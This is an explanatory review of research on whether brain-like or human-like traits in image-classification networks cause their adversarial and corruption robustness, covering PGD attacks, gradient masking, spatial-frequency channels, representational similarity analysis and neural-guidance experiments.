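# Human-like representations and robustness in vision models: telling causes from by-products

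## What do "robust" and "human-like" mean for a vision model?

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and returns a judgement about it, usually the name of the main object. Almost all current vision models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. Training on large sets of labelled photographs determines the strengths of the connections between units (the weights). These networks match or surpass people on many recognition tasks, but they also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, anyone who can read a network's weights can compute a change to a photograph that a person would not notice but that makes the network name the wrong object.

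Some researchers try to fix this weakness by making networks more like the human visual system. Neural guidance, which trains a network to predict activity in the visual cortex while it learns to classify, makes networks harder to fool. These networks also become more human-like in other ways, such as relying more on coarse image structure. It is hard to tell whether those traits cause the robustness or only accompany it, partly because "robust" and "human-like" each cover several measurements that do not always agree.

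### Adversarial perturbations

Training and attacking a network both work through the loss, a number that expresses how wrong the network's output is for an image with a known label. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. An adversarial perturbation is the change that raises the loss most among all changes within a size limit. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, the central study on the question of cause and by-product, write it as

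τ = argmax ℓ(f(x + τ), y), subject to ‖τ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its true label, f the model, ℓ the loss and ε the size limit.

The limit is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that under this norm the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε. Digital images store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε is usually written as a fraction of 255. With ε = 4/255, each colour value of each pixel may go up or down by at most four steps, about 1.6% of the full range. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. The attacker chooses the direction of change for each one, and the small changes add up inside the network even though none is visible alone.

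Nobody can compute the exact worst change for a network of realistic size, so attackers search for a good approximation. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here L is the loss again and θ stands for the weights. The search usually starts from the photograph plus random noise within the limit. The attacker then computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. Each value moves by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original photograph, and the cycle repeats. (The name has "descent" in it because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

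Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, the attack can change it by at most 4, and each step moves it by 3. The random start might put the pixel at 102. A positive gradient then moves it to 105, and the projection returns it to 104. By the next round the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient at this pixel may have turned negative, in which case the pixel drops to 101.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version of PGD, with a single jump of size ε. It is weaker because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. PGD could in principle get stuck on a poor local peak, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, which is their main reason for conjecturing that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

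Accuracy at a single ε can mislead, because a model may do well at 1/255 and fail at 3/255. Researchers therefore repeat the attack at several limits, plot accuracy against ε and take the area under the curve, called the robust AUC. Shao and colleagues use seven limits, from 1/255 to 7/255. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 70, 50, 33, 20, 12, 7 and 4% at those limits. Joining the points with straight lines and treating each 1/255 step as one unit wide gives an area of 159. Model B, with 50, 42, 34, 25, 18, 11 and 8%, has the same area, although A is far more accurate under the weakest attack and B is twice as accurate under the strongest. The area is therefore convenient for ranking models but doesn't show where their curves differ. It also tends to rise with accuracy on clean images, because a model that misclassifies the original photograph will seldom classify the attacked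 one correctly. This is a good reason to report clean accuracy next to the robust AUC, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any robustness figure.

### Ordinary damage to images

Corruption robustness concerns image damage that is not designed to fool the model, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to photographs from ImageNet, the field's standard image collection. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They define corruption robustness as the model's average accuracy over a range of corruptions, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the worst small change tailored to that model.

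A model's average performance can be much better than its worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it immediately. A network can therefore do well on images with fog and noise and still fail under a PGD attack.

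A network's accuracy on clean images also affects its corruption score. Hendrycks and Dietterich scale errors on corrupted images so that AlexNet, an early deep network, scores 100. The later ResNet-50 scores 76.7, a clear improvement. But when they counted only the accuracy each network lost between clean and corrupted images, the ResNets improved negligibly on AlexNet. The newer networks' better scores came mostly from recognising objects better in general.

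### Gradient masking

Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If PGD fails on an image, there may be no adversarial perturbation within the limit, or PGD may have missed one. The common reason for missing one is gradient masking, where the model's gradient no longer points towards the perturbations that would fool it. Carlini and colleagues note that masking can make the attack fail without shrinking the space of adversarial perturbations. For instance, a model whose outputs saturate can have a loss so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though images that fool the model may still lie a few brightness steps away.

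Gradient masking has misled many researchers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one machine-learning conference depended on it. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also listed signs of masking: FGSM beats PGD, even though PGD is the stronger search; random guessing within the limit finds adversarial images where PGD finds none; a larger ε doesn't make the attack succeed more often; or the attack sometimes fails even with no limit. A model that shows any of these signs probably has a masked gradient, but a model that shows none may have one too.

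The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for the particular model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, most of which had already undergone some adaptive testing, and concluded that designing such attacks can't be automated. A later defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", is directly relevant to human-like vision. It classified each image from several noisy copies at different resolutions and combined predictions from several layers. Changes that fooled it looked to people like the wrong class, which seemed a good sign because many robust models share that property. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it kept 48% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at ε = 8/255.

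Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) brought that figure down to 14% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They made an easier version of the defence that combined layers by plain averaging, computed adversarial images against it, and transferred them to the real one. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws, so that the defence's own noise no longer hid the gradient's direction. They concluded that arguments from the human visual system are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness". The same caution applies to brain-like networks that were not built as defences, because a change in architecture or training can mask gradients by accident.

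### Spatial frequency

Much of the debate about human-like vision concerns the scale of the image structure that a model uses, from coarse to fine. Researchers describe this structure in terms of gratings, which are patterns of light and dark bars whose brightness follows a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of complete light-dark cycles that fit across the image, measured in cycles per image (cpi). Broad shapes and gradual shading lie at low frequencies, while fur, fabric and sharp outlines need high ones.

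The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of such gratings. For each frequency and orientation, given by a pair of coordinates (u, v), it returns

X(u, v) = A(u, v) · e^(iφ(u, v))

The amplitude A is the strength of the grating, and its square is the power. The phase φ sets where the bars fall. The distance √(u² + v²) is the grating's frequency, regardless of orientation. Recognition depends on phase because edges appear where the bars of many gratings line up. Randomising the phases therefore makes the objects in a photograph unrecognisable, even though every grating keeps its strength. Randomising the phases of only some frequencies spoils the content at those frequencies and leaves the rest usable.

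A digital image has a maximum spatial frequency because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark pixel. A row of 224 pixels, the standard width for ImageNet networks, therefore holds at most 112 cycles. Researchers divide the range below that into octaves, each a doubling of frequency: 3.5 to 7 cycles per image (cpi), 7 to 14, 14 to 28, 28 to 56, and 56 to 112. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) found that added noise disrupts human object recognition most in the octave from 28 to 56 cpi, where a cycle is between eight and four pixels wide. Later work calls this octave the human channel.

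Shao and colleagues use "spectral bias" to mean a model's preference for some of these frequencies over others. *Beyond Compression* (2026) calls much the same thing "frequency bias". In machine-learning theory, however, "spectral bias" has an older meaning. It is a tendency to learn smooth functions first, where "smooth" means that the output changes slowly as the input changes, and it has nothing to do with coarse or fine detail in pictures. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, and the network fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast ones were larger. *Spectral methods* (2026) still uses the term in this older sense.

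In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) distinguish the two senses as image frequency and function frequency. A classifier that responds only to the strength of a very fine texture, and whose output rises gently as the texture gets stronger, depends on high image frequencies through a low-frequency function. A classifier whose answer flips back and forth as the whole picture brightens depends on low image frequencies through a high-frequency function. The two senses are partly related in practice, since Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that networks most easily learn functions that vary along the low image frequencies common in photographs. But a result about one is not evidence about the other. From here on, "spectral bias" refers to image frequency.

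### Four ways to be human-like

In its most literal sense, "human-like" describes how well a network's internal activity predicts recordings from a visual area of the brain when both process the same images. Researchers can also compare representational geometry, meaning which images the network and the brain treat as alike and which as different. Other measures compare behaviour. Two networks with equal accuracy can differ in whether they err on the same images as people do (error consistency), or in whether they pick the same odd one out from three pictures. Lastly, a network may rely on the same cues as people, such as an object's outline rather than its surface texture, or use the same regions of the picture or the same band of spatial frequencies.

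These senses of "human-like" agree only weakly. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 models on 69 measures of likeness to human or monkey vision. The average correlation between measures was 0.198, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and some pairs correlated negatively. One measure, the similarity between the image regions that models and people attend to, did not correlate significantly with any other measure tested. The claim that a network is "more human-like" is therefore incomplete without a named measure, and a gain in robustness that comes with one kind of likeness may not come with another.

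### Comparing geometries by hand

Representational geometry needs its own method because there is no predefined match between the measurements from a brain scan and those from a network layer. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) yields one number per voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, while a network layer yields one number per artificial unit. Representational similarity analysis avoids having to match voxels to units by comparing the distances between images in each system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure, which is short enough to work through on four images with invented data.

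Suppose that a brain region has two voxels, and that photographs of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck evoke the activity patterns (1, 5), (2, 5), (7, 1) and (7, 3). The Euclidean distance between two patterns is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the cat and the car that is √(6² + 4²) = 7.21. All the distances together form the region's dissimilarity matrix:

| Brain | cat | dog | car | truck |
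|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1.00 | 7.21 | 6.32 |
| dog | 1.00 | 0 | 6.40 | 5.39 |
| car | 7.21 | 6.40 | 0 | 2.00 |
| truck | 6.32 | 5.39 | 2.00 | 0 |

The network layer has three units, and its patterns for the same photographs are (1, 0, 1), (3, 1, 3), (7, 4, 5) and (3, 2, 3):

| Network | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3.00 | 8.25 | 3.46 |
| dog | 3.00 | 0 | 5.39 | 1.00 |
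| car | 8.25 | 5.39 | 0 | 4.90 |
| truck | 3.46 | 1.00 | 4.90 | 0 |

Each matrix holds six different pairs. The next step ranks them from the closest to the farthest and compares the ranks:

| Pair | Brain rank | Network rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–truck | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| cat–truck | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| dog–car | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| cat–car | 6 | 6 | 0 |

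The squared differences add up to 10. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs without ties is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 60/210, or about 0.71. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks over raw distances because fMRI may reflect neural activity non-linearly, so it is only safe to predict the order of the distances. Tripling every activity value in the network would leave ρ unchanged.

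This network places the dog closest to the truck, perhaps because both photographs have grass in the background, whereas the brain region keeps animals and vehicles apart. The value is still 0.71, which looks like good agreement. Shao and colleagues apply the same method to 1,000 photographs, or 499,500 pairs, and at that scale nobody can tell from the single number which pairs a network has got wrong.

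## What happens when a network is trained to imitate the visual cortex?

A dissimilarity matrix from the brain can also serve as a training target. Some researchers add the mismatch between the network's matrix and the brain's to the loss, so that training reduces it while the network learns to classify. Others train the network to predict the brain activity itself. Both methods have made networks more robust, in studies that used recordings from mice, monkeys and people.

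Most of these recordings come from the ventral visual stream, a chain of cortical regions that primates use to recognise objects. It runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). V1 responds to simple features such as edges, while IT's response to an object changes much less when the object moves or changes size. If this growing stability is what makes human vision robust, imitating a late region should help a network more than imitating an early one.

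### Mouse and monkey recordings

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, worked with mice because genetic tools allowed them to record about 8,000 neurons at once. The mice viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs. A neuron's response to the same photograph varies a great deal from one viewing to the next, so Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the responses and computed the similarity of each pair of images from its predictions. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, to classify small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) with the loss

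L = L_task + α · [arctanh(S_CNN) − arctanh(S_neural)]²

S_neural is the similarity of two images in the mouse cortex, and S_CNN is their similarity in the network. Both range from −1 to 1. α sets how much the mismatch between them counts. Arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, so a mismatch between 0.90 and 0.95 is penalized about fifty times as much as one between 0.10 and 0.15.

Under the heaviest random noise, this network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without brain data. Its robustness to adversarial perturbations improved far less. For each of 1,000 images, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's classification. The median size under the ℓ∞ norm rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 of the brightness range, and both values are smaller than one step on a 255-step brightness scale. Adversarial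 training, in which a network learns from adversarial images, gave a median of 0.029.

In control experiments, a scrambled similarity matrix raised the median to 0.0030, and a matrix from another trained network, VGG19, raised it to 0.0028. More than half of the adversarial gain could therefore be obtained without correct information about the mouse cortex, perhaps because any additional training objective constrains the network slightly. Li and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear which aspects of neural representation make it work", and considered this the most important open question.

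In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify images into 200 classes and to predict the responses of 458 neurons in monkey V1, with both tasks sharing the lower layers. The recordings came from two macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs. The study tested robustness only to image corruptions. The network beat an ordinary one on 9 of 14 corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital damage, but showed no gain on weather effects such as fog. The study also had a cleaner control, in which pairing the neural responses with the wrong images removed the benefit.

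Safarani and colleagues also showed that imitation can transfer robustness from one network to another. They trained the lower layers of one network on distorted images and fitted a readout from those layers to V1 activity. A second network then learned to match the readout's predictions on clean photographs. In most cases it became almost as robust as the first, although it had not been trained on distorted images. Some of the robustness gained by imitating predicted V1 activity can therefore come from the network that makes the predictions.

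They also asked whether their monkey-trained network had simply become less sensitive to fine detail. They reconstructed noisy images from the activity of a shared layer while limiting the total contrast, to show what the layer is most sensitive to. They then adjusted the original noisy images to match the reconstructions' strength at each spatial frequency. If the layer only filtered frequencies, the two sets should have looked alike. The reconstructions had less background noise and clearer edges, so a change in frequency sensitivity may be part of the explanation but not all of it. They judged this by eye on example images, and the comparison does not show whether the same holds for adversarial attacks.

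In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) recorded from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual stream, in six macaques. They trained networks to match the recordings to varying degrees and checked the match on animals left out of training. The more IT-like networks made errors more like those of people and were more robust to adversarial attacks. These gains carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training set. This suggests that the networks learned something about particular objects rather than a general rule for robust vision.

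The more recent *Monkey upload* (2026) goes beyond V1 and aligns networks with several stages of the macaque visual system. It argues that V1 is a poor target on its own because even the slightest change in the image alters its responses.

### Neural guidance

*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late regions within one brain under the same training procedure, which none of the experiments above did. It used human data and called its method neural guidance.

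The brain data come from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of high-resolution fMRI scans of people viewing everyday photographs. The main results come from one volunteer, who had the cleanest data and saw 9,841 photographs, most of them three times. Shao and colleagues averaged the responses to repeated photographs and used the activity of seven regions: V1, V2, V4, the lateral occipital region (LO), the ventral occipital region (VO), the posterior parahippocampal cortex (PHC) and the temporal occipital region (TO).

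Ten thousand photographs are too few to train a good classifier, and the volunteer had never seen the ImageNet photographs the classifier would learn. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a separate ResNet-18 for each region to predict its activity from an image. They used 8,859 of the ten thousand photographs for training and kept 982 for testing. The V1 predictor, for example, outputs 1,084 numbers that summarise the activity of the region's voxels. On the test photographs, all seven predictors did far better than predictors trained on mismatched activity, whose correlation with the real recordings was close to zero. Shao and colleagues then froze the predictors and could use them to estimate each region's response to any new photograph.

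The classifier is another ResNet-18, with two output layers, or heads, on a shared backbone. The task head names the object and the neural head predicts the region's activity. Training minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ [ ℓ(f_t(zᵢ), yᵢ) + α · ‖f_n(zᵢ) − g(xᵢ)‖² ], with zᵢ = f_s(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and zᵢ is the output of the backbone f_s. The task head is f_t, the neural head is f_n, and the frozen predictor is g. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor returns (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) for a photograph and the neural head returns (0.8, 0.1, 1.5). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.65. If the classification loss is 0.90 and α is 0.5, the photograph's total loss is 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 1.225. Training can lower this total by classifying the image better or by predicting the neural activity better, and both change the backbone.

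Training a network to predict brain activity constrains it less tightly than training it to match a similarity matrix. Li and colleagues pointed out that a linear output layer can compensate for stretching and other distortions in the layer below it. A network could therefore predict brain activity well and still have a geometry unlike the brain's. However, Shao and colleagues found in their 2026 study of the same guided networks that the geometry does move towards the brain's.

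After training, Shao and colleagues removed the neural head and attacked the remaining network, an ordinary ResNet-18. Any lasting effect of the brain data must therefore be in the weights of the backbone and the task head. The network has no extra component at test time that could hide its gradients.

### Robustness from V1 to TO

Under PGD attacks on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, all seven guided networks kept more of their accuracy than the unguided ones. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped least, and about equally. V4 helped more, LO, VO and PHC more still, and TO the most. The largest gain was 22% in accuracy, according to slides from a 2024 talk by the same group, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*.

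The 2024 study divides each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. This ratio focuses on the accuracy lost to the attack, but it can favour a weaker classifier. A network that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.50, while one that falls from 60% to 36% scores 0.60, even though it classifies fewer attacked images correctly. The 2026 study summarises the guidance results as a robust AUC, with five training runs per condition, and robustness still rises from early to late regions.

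The same rise appeared under four other attacks, including the one-step FGSM and the AutoAttack battery. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, and Shao and colleagues suspect this is because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels. The choice of objects may also matter. Shao and colleagues had picked the 50 ImageNet classes to resemble the photographs shown in the scanner, and Dapello and colleagues found no gain for objects outside the brain data.

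Shao and colleagues also tested the backbones on captioning. They froze each backbone and trained a new module on top of it to write captions. The captions held up better under attack when the backbone came from a network guided by a later region. This test did not use the original task head, so at least some of the robustness must come from the backbone.

TO's first place calls for some caution, because TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers seldom study for object recognition, and better data may explain part of its lead. About 43% of the variance in its signal came from the images rather than from measurement noise, against 29 to 32% in the other six regions, and its predictor was also the most accurate. Signal quality can't explain the whole rise, though, because LO had the noisiest recordings and still gave a larger gain than V1.

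Results from three more volunteers were similar. The order of the regions varied, but late regions consistently helped more than early ones, even where V1 and V2 had the cleaner signal. Among the late regions, though, robustness seemed to increase with data quality. These results are good evidence that early and late regions differ, but weak evidence for any finer ranking.

### What the controls rule out

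Shao and colleagues trained four comparison networks, and all four were about equally easy to fool. One, the baseline, had no neural head and learned only to classify. A comparison with the baseline alone could not rule out that adding any second task makes a network more robust.

A second network had a neural head whose target came from an untrained predictor with random weights. Such a predictor still gives each photograph its own fixed response, so the backbone has to preserve information about the image in order to match it. The failure of this control rules out the extra head and the extra loss term as the source of the gain. (The 2026 study describes the target as unstructured noise, which would make it a weaker control, since noise gives the backbone nothing to learn.)

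The last two networks used the properly trained V1 and TO predictors, but the predictor received a randomly chosen photograph instead of the one the network was classifying. The targets kept the overall statistics of brain activity but lost their connection to the image. This control rules out noise with brain-like statistics being enough. However, the backbone needs to learn little to fit these targets, because when a target is unrelated to the input, the best prediction under squared error is the average target, which the neural head can return for every image.

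Together the controls show that the gain depends on pairing each photograph with the predicted brain response to that photograph. They do not show that only a brain could supply such a target, because none of the four networks was trained to imitate an ordinary object-recognition network. Li and colleagues did run that control, with VGG as the target, and it helped less than the mouse data. Their result favours brain data as the target, but they used another species and a different loss.

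Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the result, because it gives no protection against perturbations computed on another network. Shao and colleagues computed adversarial images on the unguided network and showed them to the guided ones. The guided networks resisted these transfer attacks better than the controls did, and those guided by late regions resisted best.

### Smoothness

Guided networks also have smoother loss surfaces, meaning the loss changes more slowly as the image changes. This alone could explain their robustness. If the slope is half as steep for every image the attacker can produce, the same perturbation raises the loss by half as much.

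For each image, Shao and colleagues searched the neighbourhood that an attack could reach and recorded the steepest slope they found:

L_smooth = max ‖∇ℓ(x̂, y)‖₂, over all x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

They converted this to a score, e^(−L_smooth), that is higher for smoother surfaces. Every guided network was smoother than the controls, and smoothness rose from early to late regions in nearly the same order as robustness. The exception was V2, which scored slightly below V1.

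To find out whether smoothness was enough, they trained five more networks with weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. They varied its strength so that these networks covered about the same range of smoothness as the guided ones. Stronger weight decay made the networks more robust to PGD, so smoothness probably helps. But at matched smoothness, the guided networks resisted transfer attacks better than the weight-decay networks.

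Shao and colleagues conclude that smoothness alone cannot account for the guided networks' resistance to transfer attacks. Transfer attacks work best between networks that represent images similarly. These attacks were computed on an unguided network, and the weight-decay networks had nearly the same representational geometry as that network, while the guided networks' geometry had diverged from it. The guided networks' advantage may therefore come partly from this difference. The matched comparison does not cover attacks computed on each network directly, so smoothness could still explain much of the gain against those.

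The network that imitated an untrained predictor also had an unusual geometry, but PGD fooled it about as easily as it fooled the other controls. An unusual geometry is therefore not enough for robustness, which depends on the direction in which the geometry changes or on something else that changes with it.

Neural guidance changes many traits at once, so several could explain the gain in robustness. Guided networks rely more on the shapes of objects, and their sensitivity shifts towards low spatial frequencies and the human channel. The revised version of the study, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also reports that guided networks group images of the same category more compactly, and that training on this grouping alone reproduces the rise in robustness from early to late regions. Shao's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating ventral visual stream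 contributions to human visual robustness* (2025), considers the grouping of categories and the frequency preference as two possible explanations.

The guidance experiments cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The researchers changed only the brain data, and the traits and the robustness changed together. A trait that produces the robustness and a trait that merely accompanies it would both be stronger in the TO-guided network than in the V1-guided one, and both could disappear when the brain responses are paired with the wrong photographs. The controls therefore show that correctly matched brain data cause the gain in robustness, but not which of the inherited traits produces it.

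## Do human-likeness and robustness go together across models?

An easier way to look for a link between human-like traits and robustness is to measure both in existing networks and see whether they are correlated. If a trait produces robustness, networks with more of it should tend to be more robust, other things being equal. But existing networks usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation can mislead. Such comparisons are still useful for choosing which traits to test in experiments.

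### The human channel

Subramanian and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. They used critical band masking, which Harvey Fletcher devised to study hearing and vision researchers later applied to letters. Noise interferes with recognition only at the frequencies the observer relies on, so an experimenter can find those frequencies by adding noise to one band at a time.

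The test used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, chair and truck. Subramanian and colleagues converted them to greyscale and cut their contrast to 20%, which left room for strong noise without pushing pixels past black or white. They then added random noise confined to one of seven octaves, at one of four strengths, each double the last. They also included a condition without noise. Fourteen people took the test online and had unlimited time to pick a category for each image. The 76 networks did the same task.

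For each octave, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. A low threshold means that a little noise in that octave does a lot of damage, so the observer must rely on it. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven results, with sensitivity to noise on the vertical axis and octaves on the horizontal one. This curve is the observer's channel. Its peak gives the centre frequency, and its width halfway up gives the bandwidth:

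bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4)

where σ is the curve's standard deviation in octaves. For people σ was 0.42, which gives a bandwidth of about one octave, centred on 39.6 cpi. This is the same narrow channel that people use for letters and gratings, which is surprising, because photographs contain objects and parts of many sizes.

Seven points per curve allow only a rough estimate. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person's data separately, the average channel width was 1.43 octaves. Every network had a wider channel, from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. Each octave is a doubling of frequency, so the networks' channels spanned from about a fivefold to more than a sixtyfold range of frequencies. Coarse and fine noise that people could ignore therefore disrupted the networks.

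Across all 76 networks, channel bandwidth did not correlate significantly with adversarial robustness. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower, more human-like channels were harder to fool, although most networks in this group had so little robustness that the differences were small. By contrast, among adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels kept more accuracy under attack.

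The adversarially trained networks are the more informative group because they were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in training. Training with larger perturbations widened the channel and raised robustness, so the more robust networks were less human-like on this measure. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness within this group.

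Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggested that narrowing a network's channel to the human width might make it more robust. They left the question of whether the channel has any causal influence to later experiments, and Shao and colleagues have since steered networks towards the human channel.

The correlation among the adversarially trained networks also depends on the strength of the attack. Subramanian and colleagues used a very strong attack, with a limit of 0.1 (about 25/255). When they repeated the analysis at the more usual 4/255, the correlation disappeared. They think it disappeared because even weak adversarial training protects a network against the smaller perturbations, so the networks' scores hardly differed. The masking test also could not measure the most strongly trained networks, which scored below 50% on the low-contrast images even without noise.

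### More traits and more benchmarks

Many of the 76 networks differed in architecture as well as training, and architecture can affect both the channel and robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper avoided this problem in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. They measured each network's preference for shape over texture, its reliance on low and on high frequencies, and its critical band. They compared these traits with accuracy on four kinds of test: ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other artwork, and photographs under a PGD attack with ε = 0.5/255.

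No trait was associated with better results on all four tests. Networks with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Networks that could make some use of high frequencies did better on everything except adversarial images. Networks that relied more on low frequencies were more robust to adversarial attacks, but among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack fell again once this reliance passed a certain point. Their accuracy under attack also peaked at an intermediate preference for shape. The most accurate of them under attack decided by shape about half the time, whereas people almost always do.

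The weakness of the attack may explain part of the peaks, which otherwise look like evidence against a simple causal story. The attack barely lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on the largest perturbations, from 56% to 54%. That network ranked below others mainly because it was already less accurate on clean images.

Gavrikov and Keuper also repeated the masking test, but with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all 1,000 classes. They set each network's threshold relative to its own accuracy without noise so that they could include the strongly trained networks. The centre frequency of the channel did not correlate with any kind of performance. Their paper is inconsistent about the direction of the relation between bandwidth and adversarial robustness, so we can't tell from it whether a narrow channel helps. The channels measured with 1,000 classes also did not correlate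 with those measured with 16. A network's "channel" therefore depends a good deal on the details of the test, which weakens any conclusion from bandwidth alone.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) is the broadest survey of human-likeness. It took 118 models from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests that compare networks with primate vision, and compared their scores on 106 benchmarks with their accuracy under AutoAttack at limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. Hoak and colleagues chose these small limits so that accuracy would vary across models instead of dropping to zero for all of them.

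How brain-like a model is on average is only weakly related to how easy it is to fool. The average score on the neural benchmarks, which compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex, explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.36. The average behavioural score explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to robustness under the other two. A third group of benchmarks, which measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%.

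Individual benchmarks varied widely around these averages. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger limits, so models that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool. Correlations for the neural benchmarks tended to be more positive and changed less as the attack grew stronger. Some of the strongest positive correlations came from images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, where models that named the shape were more robust. Hoak and colleagues include several such benchmarks, but these measure nearly the same thing, so their results amount to one finding.

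### Which kind of human-likeness?

A survey's result also depends on how it combines benchmarks. Ahlert and colleagues, who found that measures of human-likeness agree only weakly, also examined Brain-Score's overall score, which is a plain average of neural and behavioural scores. The behavioural scores vary more between models, so they dominate the ranking. Behavioural scores alone explained about 95% of the variation in the overall score, while neural scores alone explained about 33%. The two top-ranked models were only 71st and 75th on the neural benchmarks. A correlation between robustness and the overall score would therefore mostly reflect behaviour.

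Even measures of the same behaviour can disagree. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined whether confusions between categories run in both directions. A classifier might often call a bear a dog but seldom call a dog a bear. They compared people and networks on 16 categories under 12 kinds of image distortion. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, but it averaged only 0.042 in those pairs, on a scale where 1 means that one category is always mistaken for the other and the reverse never happens. Networks showed an imbalance in 54% of pairs, but it averaged 0.141, and their errors were concentrated in a few categories.

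Networks trained on distorted images were more accurate than people on this test, and their overall imbalance fell into the human range. Their imbalances were weak, like people's, but affected far fewer pairs. Caglar and colleagues also found that models ranked as especially human-like on error consistency were well outside the human range on the imbalance measures. The study gives a clear case of networks that handle damaged images better than people do without making human-like errors. It did not include adversarially trained networks, so its results apply only to corruption robustness.

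### Robust classifiers that disagree with people

Photographs are an easy test of whether a robust classifier sees as people do, because any good classifier gets most of them right. Controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two models classify them differently, are a harder test. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 of them with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the four classifiers kept 42% to 62% accuracy, which is high for ImageNet.

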